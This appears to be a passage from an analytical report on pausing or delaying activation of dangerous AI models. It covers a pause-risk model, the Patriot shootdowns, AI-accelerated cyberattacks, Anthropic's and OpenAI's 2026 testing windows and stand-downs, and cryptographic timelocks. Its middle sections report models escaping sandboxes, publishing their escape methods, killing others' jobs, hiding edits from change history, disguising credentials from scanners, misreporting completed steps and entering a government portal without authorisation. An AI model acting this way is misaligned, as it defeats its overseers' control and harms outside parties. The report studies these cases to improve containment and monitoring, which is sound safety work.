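Gan models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. The main numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as judgments, not estimates. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the risk below a set ceiling and to delay no advance in capability by more than 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead.

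The risk at any moment is a rate per month:

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)·*Ḟ*]·e^(−*S*)

*F* is the capability of the strongest model, from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and *Ḟ* is how fast it is rising. *h* is the danger of running a model of that capability, and *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger one. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers in the same proportion. A pause removes the danger from new steps but not the danger from the model already running.

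The model assumes that a month of safety research at the lab's usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later risk. Nobody has measured this figure, so Gan derived it from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a regime of independent safety assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. The model also assumes that the lab obeys the rules, that its computing power doubles every six months whatever happens, and that the danger ends when the period ends.

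The growth in computing power lets the lab return to its old path after a pause. After a year it has four times as many chips, so it can repeat its original research programme with an eighth of them instead of half. Every later model is then delayed by exactly the length of the pause.

A pause of *δ* months that starts in month *t* must pass three checks:

- **Before the pause**, the risk must never have exceeded the ceiling, *c̄*.
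- **During the pause**, the running model must be under the ceiling. Its risk is *w*(*t*) = *h*(*F*(*t*))·e^(−*S*(*t*)) at the start and falls as safety research continues, so only the start needs checking.
- **After the pause**, the added safety knowledge must keep every later model under the ceiling, and the pause must not exceed the 12 months allowed.

The shortest pause that gives enough protection is the largest value, over all later months *u*, of

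ln(*λ*(*u*)/*c̄*) / (*m*(*t*)·*R*(*t*,*u*))

or zero if no later model would exceed the ceiling anyway. The top of the fraction is the reduction in risk that the model in month *u* needs. Below it, *m* is the safety knowledge gained per month of pause, and *R* is the share of that knowledge that still applies to the later model.

Under Gan's Proposition 6, a pause keeps both promises if and only if it passes all three checks. A regulator that doesn't know how productive safety research is can run the checks with the lowest productivity it can't rule out. A pause that passes at that level will also pass if research turns out to be more productive. The result covers only a single pause followed by the original development path, so a failed check doesn't prove that every other policy would fail.

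In the numerical example, the pause lasts 12 months and the lab moves its chips from capability research to safety work. As models improve, safety research becomes three times as productive over the whole period, but half of what the lab learns at the start no longer applies by the end.

| Ceiling (rate per month) | Chance of catastrophe in a month at the ceiling | Starting months that pass | Best start that passes | Fall in total chance of catastrophe |
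|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0492 | 5% | None | – | – |
| 0.15 | 14% | 13.5 to 15.8 | 13.5 | 43 points |
| 0.30 | 26% | 8.5 to 16.7 | 9.2 | 48 points |
| 0.50 | 39% | 0 to 17.2 | 9.2 | 48 points |

Under the loosest ceiling, every start before month 17.2 passes. After that, the risk has already exceeded the ceiling, and later research cannot undo this. But this ceiling allows a 39% chance of catastrophe in a single month, which a regulator would hardly accept, so month 17.2 should not be treated as a practical deadline. Under a ceiling of 0.15 a month, the pause can start too early as well as too late. If it starts before month 13.5, the lab would learn too little of lasting use to protect the final models. Under the strictest ceiling, no starting date works, because even an immediate pause would need to last 35.5 months.

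A late pause can also increase the risk. Gan values a short pause at *mA* − *w* per month, where *A* is the total risk still ahead. As in the simple model, this weighs what people learn by waiting against the risk of waiting. In the main scenario, where safety research stays equally productive and its results keep their value, a month of pause at the start is well worthwhile if the lab continues its usual safety work. From month 15.9 the value is negative, because the running model is by then so dangerous that a month of exposure adds more risk than a month of research removes. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause lowers the risk if it starts early, because the lab resumes with more chips and spends less time with each dangerous model. One that starts after month 12.8 raises it.

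Putting the running model on standby during the pause would remove most of *w*, so a late pause would be much less harmful. Gan doesn't model this. The lab might also learn more slowly if its safety researchers could not run the model they were trying to understand.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Any activation delay also relies on people knowing what their orders will make the system do. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a misunderstanding about what an order would do helped cause a fatal accident with Patriot, an American air-defence system that fires at aircraft and incoming missiles. Patriot fires only if an operator approves when it is in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

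On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. The system had mistaken the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators blamed a failure in the aircraft's identification equipment and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the British inquiry also faulted the system's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the training.

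Commanders then told Patriot units to put their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look before any shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Army's study of the shootdowns, reports that the control system stayed in automatic mode. It kept tracking objects, selecting targets and deciding when to fire, but it could not fire until a launcher returned to ready status.

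Some days later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. According to Breaking Defense, the launchers reconnected to the fire-control computer, which was still in automatic mode and ordered them to fire, and the first available launcher did. While searching for the false target, the interceptor hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

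This account of standby rests mainly on Hawley. The public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, doesn't discuss the launchers' status, and the full report is classified. The summary does support the wider picture of a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software. Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very low error rate could produce about as many false targets as real ones.

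Standby put an extra step between the false track and the shot, but the director did not use that step to check whether the track was real. The order that ended standby also, in effect, authorised firing. An AI system could fail in the same way if staff load a sealed model for a test and its software immediately resumes a queue of unfinished tasks. To prevent this, the activation sequence should include a stage where the model is loaded but has no pending tasks and no access to tools, and it should require a separate command to let the model act.

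Extra time may not help if the evidence is hard to read. *Machine Failing* also covers the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. About four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display had no indicator for changes in altitude, so operators had to calculate them from readings taken at different times.

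After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force required its own approval for every shot, even in self-defence. Luckily, no more missiles came. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, and Hawley says the rule took Patriot out of the fight.

### Defending networks against fast attacks

The best case for a short delay comes from computer security, where an attack may succeed before a review committee can meet. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes a 2026 attack on PaperCut, a program that manages printers. Four days after a public warning about flaws in the program, an attacker began using AI to build and test ways to exploit them, and compromised the first real victim less than four hours later. The security firm GreyNoise eventually identified at least 395 affected organisations in 48 countries. *The Exploit Was the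 Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article for the investment firm a16z, reports that the attacker compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds when the main campaign began. However, the attacker gained administrator control over the wider network at only 12 identified organisations, which limited the damage.

Defenders may not get even four days' warning. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from little more than a rumour about it, before a patch was public. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports that in October 2026 someone tried to exploit serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, four days before the official fix came out. If a company's sealed model were the best tool against such attacks, a five-day delay would make it useless when it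 was most needed. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues for defences that work at machine speed, though the consultancy has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Hawley criticises how the Army used Patriot's automatic mode but accepts that human operators could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles without it.

The simple model needs adjusting for these cases because it assumes that every day of waiting adds the same loss. In a fast attack, most of the damage comes early and further waiting adds little. Suppose that the company loses 10 units for each of the four urgent needs it misses completely, and that the loss per need after a delay of *d* days is 10·(1 − e^(−4*d*)), so most of it occurs within six hours. If everything else is as in the first example, the yearly loss is 100 units with no delay, about 114 with a six-hour delay, 100 with a one-day delay and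 41 with a ten-day delay. A short delay is a poor compromise here because it is too slow for the emergency and too brief to reveal many mistakes. The company should either have the system ready at once or stop counting on it for these emergencies. If missing all the urgent needs caused a loss of more than 100 units a year, the best delay would be zero.

The speed of automated systems can also be a reason to add delays, when those systems cause the damage. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another in a feedback loop. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that people find it harder to intervene when automated agents act much faster than humans can. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests a compulsory delay between an AI agent's decision and the resulting market transaction, so that regulators, providers and other agents have time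 to respond.

### Keeping a weaker system ready

A company may be able to avoid choosing between speed and safety in some emergencies by keeping a weaker, safer AI system running while the dangerous one is on standby. In the first example, if the weaker system handled three of the four urgent needs each year, the best delay for the dangerous system would rise from 5 days to about 8, and the yearly loss would fall from 28 units to about 10. This assumes that the weaker system does no serious harm.

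A weaker system will often be good enough. Ezra and Zhang note that the PaperCut attacker used a cheap open-weight model, so defenders against that campaign were not facing the best AI available. In TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'*, the head of the security company Intruder says that generally available models can already find new flaws when experienced researchers direct them. The article argues from this that restricting the strongest models is not a practical safeguard, but the same evidence suggests that defenders can do much of their work without those models.

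Defenders may also need other improvements more than they need better AI. The Costa Rica News cites an industry report in which the median time organisations took to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days. Waiting five days for a stronger model matters less if the repair then takes six weeks. Eurasia Review recommends restricting remote access, containing intrusions quickly and agreeing on emergency restrictions in advance, all of which organisations can do without the most powerful model.

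A weaker defensive system could be outmatched by an attacker with access to a leading model. Hacktron's *php2shell* describes a test in which the security firm gave five models a working attack on the PHP flaws and asked them to adapt it to a realistic, isolated test site. Two leading closed models succeeded, one in about three and a half hours and the other in about six. The three open-weight models failed, one after more than 20 hours. This is limited evidence, since it comes from a single test of attacking, not defending.

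The arrangement therefore works best while attackers are also using weaker models. Commey's analysis implies that this advantage is temporary if attackers can steal, copy or build substitutes. The company has to keep comparing its ready system with what attackers can obtain, because a delay that suits the sealed model this year may be too long once attackers can download a similar model.

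## Waiting periods, stand-downs and restarts at AI companies

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back or stopped their own models while staff looked for problems. Anthropic kept a new model out of its engineers' tools for a day while staff examined it. OpenAI stopped parts of its research at least four times because a model had misbehaved or looked too dangerous, and each time had to decide when to restart. In most of these cases, someone was still running the model for tests, so it was not strictly on standby. But the episodes show how much a company can learn during a wait and how fast it can stop a running model.

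### Anthropic's 24-hour window

Anthropic had let staff start using earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. That version could go straight into agentic tools such as Claude Code, which writes software and runs commands on an engineer's computer. Claude Mythos Preview improved so much in training that Anthropic changed this practice. It feared that a misaligned model (one with aims its developers did not intend) might act against the company from inside the company's systems.

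During the 24 hours, when only a small group could use the model, specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran their checks side by side. As Anthropic describes them, the checks included these:

- The team gave the model a week's worth of real requests that engineers had sent to coding agents, and monitored what it did with them.
- In an automated audit, a second AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour. The team repeated the audit after suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test.
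- Other tests looked for deliberate underperformance on dangerous tasks, for skill at evading safeguards, and for how much reasoning the model could do without writing it down.
- Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team found no sign of a coherent hidden goal and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about malicious instructions it had received instead of following them. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out or submitted proofs it knew to be wrong. Research leadership lifted the block, and wider internal use began on 24 February.

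### What a day of testing missed

Between then and the public announcement six weeks later, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a locked-down computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. The computer was separate from the machines that held the model's weights, and the model showed no ability to reach those machines. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation job, it ended every similar job that anyone was running. In rare cases it tried to hide what it had done, for example by keeping its edits out of a file's change history.

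Anthropic admits that the window caught none of the most concerning behaviours, and that it didn't know how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff. It says the window missed these behaviours partly because they tended to appear during long agentic sessions, which are hard to imitate with the automated auditor, and partly because the small testing group limited the variety of tasks the model faced.

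Another reason is that the behaviours were rare. If a behaviour occurs in a share *r* of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent sessions is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Anthropic's later monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. If those limits were the rates per session, Anthropic's full automated audit of 2,300 sessions would have roughly a one in five chance of including even one attempt to get round restrictions, and roughly a one in 400 chance of including a clear cover-up. A 95% chance would take some 30,000 sessions for the first and three million for the second. The real odds may be higher because many audit scenarios are designed to provoke trouble, or lower because audit sessions are shorter than real work.

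The 24-hour minimum wait also became, in effect, a deadline for gathering evidence. Staff chose lightweight checks that they could finish in a day, and the company says the time limit encouraged them to concentrate on the most blatant failures. A second day with the same few testers would probably have added little, but more testers with restricted permissions, working on a wider range of long tasks, might have found more.

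An evidence gate that only checks whether a new model behaves better than its predecessor can also let through a riskier model. Mythos Preview would have passed such a gate, because all its versions looked safer than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on every test that isolated the model's tendencies from its abilities. Yet Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview probably carries the greatest alignment risk of any model it has released. It compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. A more capable model gets harder work and less supervision, and does more damage when it goes wrong.

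According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), earlier models gave no sign of pursuing dangerous goals in wide use, which is some evidence that the company's methods don't produce models with such goals. Anthropic gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than usual. This suggests that larger jumps call for longer or more thorough gates, since a company can rely less on what it learned from earlier models.

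The same document reports errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during the model's development. Anthropic did not think these errors created significant risk at this level of capability, but it said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. It still considered the 24-hour window worth having and promised to repeat it for future models. It planned to rehearse the tests on an earlier version to find technical problems before the window began, and to run more of the tests inside the agentic tools that staff use.

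### OpenAI's stand-downs

Anthropic's window came before wide internal use. OpenAI's pauses mostly came after something had gone wrong, and they differed in how much they stopped.

| Stand-down | What stopped | What continued | What OpenAI wanted before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model, before July | Internal use of the model | Tests with new safeguards | Better results on past failures |
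| After the Hugging Face break-in, July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | Work without those abilities | A secure set-up for each type of work |
| August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, with no end date | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
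| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Attempts by AI agents to break the company's defences | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attempts to break in |

#### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's long-horizon model was built for very long tasks, and the company had used it to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company used, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The restricted environment it ran in was supposed to prevent this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness and got out.

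OpenAI says earlier models gave up at this point. The hour matters for anyone designing a waiting period, because a 30-minute test would have shown the model respecting its limits. In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. Each step in such a sequence can look harmless to a reviewer who sees only that step.

The monitor that OpenAI added during the pause tracks each session as a whole and can suspend it until the user has reviewed what happened. The company also found that the model became worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, and trained it to remember them better. When staff replayed past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

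This evidence was relevant but fairly thin, because the cases were few and all came from failures the company already knew about. OpenAI notes that the model would not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, because its outputs vary and staff could not recreate the conditions exactly. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating may be partly due to luck. Several weeks after the restart, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

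A stand-down also does nothing about what a model has already released. OpenAI quickly closed the contest entry on GitHub, but other contestants had seen and used the method, and at least six later record-breaking entries cited it. Claude Opus 4.7, which another company had set to work on the same contest, also found the entry and built on it. The leaked method was a harmless improvement in training. If it had been a way to attack software, switching off the model that found it would have done little to stop others from using it.

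#### The sealed prototype

In July, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access.

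This episode is the closest of the year's to a true standby state, with a delay that depends on who controls reactivation. OpenAI could do this easily because no customer relied on the prototype. It would have been much harder with a model that millions of people used.

For its other research models, OpenAI stopped every run that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining types of work one by one. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed more changes first. Restarting in stages let safe work resume early but required a separate decision for each type of work.

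#### The August pause

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. The term comes from the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI uses it for models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. The company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, even though Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

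OpenAI acted on the possibility that Astra was dangerous, before it had firm proof, and the precaution turned out to be justified. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that further tests put the model at the Critical level, the first to receive that rating. If the company had kept working normally until those tests were complete, it would have spent weeks developing a Critical-level model under security rules meant for weaker ones.

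The fullest account of the summer's pauses is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. By then the two-week pause in reinforcement learning was over, but the largest planned run and a significant share of the work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new, more secure environments first, which makes sense because this research was meant to supply the evidence for restarting everything else.

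OpenAI also found gaps in its monitoring, which had concentrated on internal deployments of its frontier models and on their main reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover every run that used tools. The company extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tool-based evaluations of models at or above the level of Sol, an earlier model. For Astra, monitoring covered every use with tools. In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

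OpenAI added a stopping rule to this system. If the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because the default is to pause if the teams are undecided, though a person still has to carry out the pause.

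### Two and a half hours

On 20 September, a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements OpenAI had made after July were insufficient.

The incident gives an unusually clear measurement of stand-down time. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* and the Romanian news report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, by Mediafax.

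| Step | OpenAI's August target | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alert | Within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious | About 15 minutes after the model got out |
| A person starts to look | The system pages staff | 3 minutes later |
| The run stops | Within 30 minutes, unless staff show that the alarm is false | About two and a half hours after the alert |

The monitoring worked well and the reviewer was prompt. An automatic stop should then have ended the run, but it failed, and staff shut the run down by hand. If the alert counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, then under the August rule the run should have been paused about 45 minutes after the model got out, some two hours before it ended.

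In September, two and a half hours passed between the alert and the stop, which is a long time for a capable agent. The long-horizon model needed only one hour to find its way out of an enclosure, and the PaperCut attacker broke into several organisations within seconds. Nothing so serious seems to have happened in September, but there was no protection during the delay.

The response may have been slow partly because of how the monitoring system and staff judged such alerts, since a reviewer has little reason to hurry when an alert is rated low. OpenAI's review found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and the monitor had rated some of these less severe than it should have. In some cases, the agent's failure to get the information it was seeking was treated as evidence that it had not got out at all.

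Whether to stop a run before or after reviewing an alert is partly a matter of arithmetic. As an illustration, suppose that a share *p* of serious alerts are real, a real incident does harm *h* per hour, and an hour of needless stoppage costs *c*. If a review takes *v* hours, stopping first costs (1 − *p*)·*c*·*v* on average, and letting the run continue costs *p*·*h*·*v*. It is better to stop first when

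*h*/*c* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

If one alert in twenty is real, pausing the run during the review is better than letting it continue only if an hour of a real incident does more than 19 times the harm of an idle hour. That seems likely for a model with strong hacking skills, provided staff can resume the run without losing work. A quicker review reduces the loss under either policy, but it doesn't change which one is better.

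These times also assume that somebody receives an alert. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines got into an Australian government health services portal without authorisation. According to Mediafax, OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August, 54 days later, when it reviewed its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The authorities said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data. Even a perfect off switch would not have helped during those 54 days, because nobody knew of a reason to use it.

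### The pause that followed

OpenAI first stopped the affected run. It then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The company had relied on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough. This one assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption. Monitoring did detect the successful attempt, but the wrongly rated cases weakened the second assumption.

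OpenAI decided never to resume training a model that had bypassed internet restrictions, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), even though the training process had correctly penalised what the model did. A penalty can make a behaviour less common in future, but it is applied only after the behaviour has occurred. Mediafax reported that the company planned to start a new training run with extra alignment measures and tests.

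During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents, which ran on the company's models with the strongest cyber skills, found previously unknown software flaws, as well as mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that these weaknesses let agents escape, move between systems and reach the internet. Agents also found ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. Its developers had fixed the error in February without realising it was a security problem, and had not released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

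The evidence for restarting dangerous models came largely from running such models. If OpenAI had stopped using every model with strong hacking skills, it would have had to rely on human testers and weaker models, and might have missed flaws that its best models could exploit. A company that wants to put its most capable model on standby may first need to use that model, or one like it, to test the security controls.

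Training and internal use resumed on 1 October. News reports put the pause at 11 days, counted from the incident on 20 September. OpenAI also dates the pause from 20 September in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). In its incident report, however, the company says it decided to stop the affected run before it decided to stop everything else, so the full pause was probably shorter than 11 days.

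OpenAI kept some restrictions after the restart. Its frontier models now train without access to the live internet, using a stored copy of parts of the web instead. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development need tighter containment than models that customers use, because they may not yet have had all their safety training. Two independent controls now block the route the model took in September, and either is enough by itself. The company has also set aside computing power for continuous attacks on its own defences, and the results are now part of the safety case for each decision to proceed.

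### How much evidence is enough to restart

Under the published conditions for ending the September pause, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more testing of its defences. The testing condition had no pass mark, so the company could have met it whatever the results. The tests revealed several ways out, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it restarted.

In its later summary, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This apparent standard is much weaker than finding no route at all. A model might still get out with some effort, or get out without hiding its activity, in which case safety depends on how quickly staff respond to an alert. OpenAI says it improved its shutdown systems before the restart. After September, a timed drill in which staff stop a live run would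 have been more convincing evidence than another search for security holes.

Other conditions were even less specific. The largest training run was to stay on hold until there was "more evidence of alignment". Training will remain offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't say what those improvements would look like. Some vagueness is unavoidable because nobody yet knows how to measure alignment well, but it could also let commercial pressure influence the decision to restart. OpenAI said its security work had brought great cost and delays to its research, and the people judging the evidence worked for the company whose research was being delayed. Setting the threshold before testing begins would make it harder to weaken.

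The companies' written rules account for only part of what they did, and managers in a hurry can drop safeguards that the rules don't require. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios, but the company said the risks now called for going beyond the framework. Anthropic introduced its 24-hour window for the occasion. It also states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent set of rules, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. For a model significantly more capable than its predecessors, the policy required the company to explain publicly how the model changed its assessment of the risks.

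Nearly all the problems in these episodes came from models in training, testing or internal use. This supports the Anthropic spokesperson's remark to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Outsiders therefore learn of most problems only when a company reports them. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI safety, tested OpenAI's internal safeguards in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times reported that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. Neither group had verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after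 training resumed.

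## Locks that enforce a delay

Managers decided how long Anthropic's 24-hour window and OpenAI's pauses lasted, and could have ended them early. A lock makes a delay harder to cut short. It can require several people to agree, a slow computation to finish, hardware to receive permission to run, or someone to travel some distance.

Most locks on a stored model control access to an encryption key rather than to the weights themselves. Staff encrypt the weights, which may fill terabytes, with a key short enough to write on a postcard. Nobody can run the model from the encrypted files alone, so the company can focus on delaying access to the key.

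### People who must agree

A two-person rule prevents anyone from completing a dangerous action alone. Nuclear weapons have permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon unusable unless several authorised people take part in unlocking it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) treat these links as a precedent for controlling AI workloads. They propose that several parties control the "start switch" for the riskiest training runs and inference jobs through digital votes and vetoes, or that a third party hold the switch for them. They warn that this would give great power to anyone with a veto.

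A permissive action link controls who can unlock a nuclear weapon, but it doesn't impose a minimum wait. A country that wants to be able to launch within minutes could hardly accept a lock that imposed one. An AI company that copies the idea gets protection against a lone insider, but the only delay is the time it takes to collect the approvals.

Nobody has yet built a version in which governments or companies jointly approve training runs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 hardware controls by how close they are to use. One open question is what should happen when one party doesn't answer. A single company can lock up a stored model more easily, using a standard method called secret sharing.

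In 1979, Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key into shares so that any group of holders of a chosen size can rebuild it. For a key that any three of five people can rebuild, the method uses a curve of the form *k* + *bx* + *cx*², where *k* is the key. Each share is a point on the curve, and it takes three points to work out the curve.

Suppose the key is 7. The company picks two random numbers, 3 and 5, and calculates 7 + 3*x* + 5*x*² for *x* = 1 to 5, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. It gives each holder one result and erases everything else.

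| Holder (*x*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 15 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 11 |

The key is the value of the curve at *x* = 0. Holders 1, 2 and 3 find it by calculating 3·15 − 3·16 + 10 = 7. Holders 2, 3 and 4 calculate 6·16 − 8·10 + 3·14 = 58, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part. Two holders learn nothing about the key by pooling their shares, because exactly one curve fits both shares for each possible key from 0 to 16. Real schemes use the same arithmetic with enormous numbers.

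If the five holders promise to wait five days before handing over their shares, the delay lasts only until three of them hand theirs over. An executive who persuades three holders to break the promise can have the key the same afternoon, even if the other two wait. Three holders who refuse or can't be reached can also block every activation.

Splitting the key into shares also protects only the first use. Whoever combines the shares sees the whole key and can keep it, then use it again without anyone else's agreement. To prevent this, staff should combine the shares inside a sealed device that never reveals the key, and encrypt the weights with a new key after each activation.

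### Mathematics that takes time

A timelock can also require a long calculation to find the key. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, proposed a calculation that extra computers barely speed up. By contrast, finding a short key by trying every possibility would take a thousand computers a thousandth of the time it would take one.

The creator of the puzzle multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *N*. Starting from a number *a*, the solver must square it, divide by *N*, keep the remainder, square that, and so on *t* times. The result is

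*b* = *a*^(2^*t*) mod *N*

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. The creator publishes *N*, *a*, *t* and the sum of *b* and the key (mod *N*), then erases the primes. To set a delay, the creator chooses *t* as the number of seconds multiplied by the number of squarings a solver can do per second.

With *p* = 11 and *q* = 23, *N* is 253. If *a* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver calculates

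2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71

If the key is 100, the creator publishes 171, and the solver subtracts 71 to recover it. The solver must finish each squaring before starting the next, so a second computer would not speed up the work. Nobody has proved that no faster method exists, but cryptographers have looked for one since 1996.

The creator can use the primes as a shortcut. Powers of 2 mod 253 repeat every (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 220 steps, so the creator can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after dividing by 220, which is 144. Since 144 = 128 + 16, the creator multiplies 2¹²⁸ by 2¹⁶. Mod 253 these are 36 and 9, and their product, 324, leaves a remainder of 71 when divided by 253. This saves little effort in the example, but with a 616-digit *N* the creator needs only a few thousand multiplications even if the solver needs trillions. Anyone who keeps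 the primes or factors *N* can skip the delay.

#### A 35-year puzzle that lasted 20

In 1999, Ronald Rivest set a puzzle called LCS35 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. A time capsule was to be opened with the puzzle's solution about 35 years later. The puzzle used a 616-digit number, *N*, and required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings, according to The Register (2019).

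Rivest explained how he had chosen this number in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. He estimated that a computer could do 3,000 squarings per second in 1999, and assumed that speeds would rise by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019 after running an ordinary desktop processor for a little over three years. A second team finished on 10 May after two months, using a chip it had programmed for the task. The last three rates below are calculated from these figures.

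| Machine | Squarings per second |
|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 1999 | 3,000 |
| Rivest's forecast for 2016, when Fabrot started | About 50,000 |
| Fabrot's desktop processor | About 780,000 |
| The second team's programmed chip | About 15 million |

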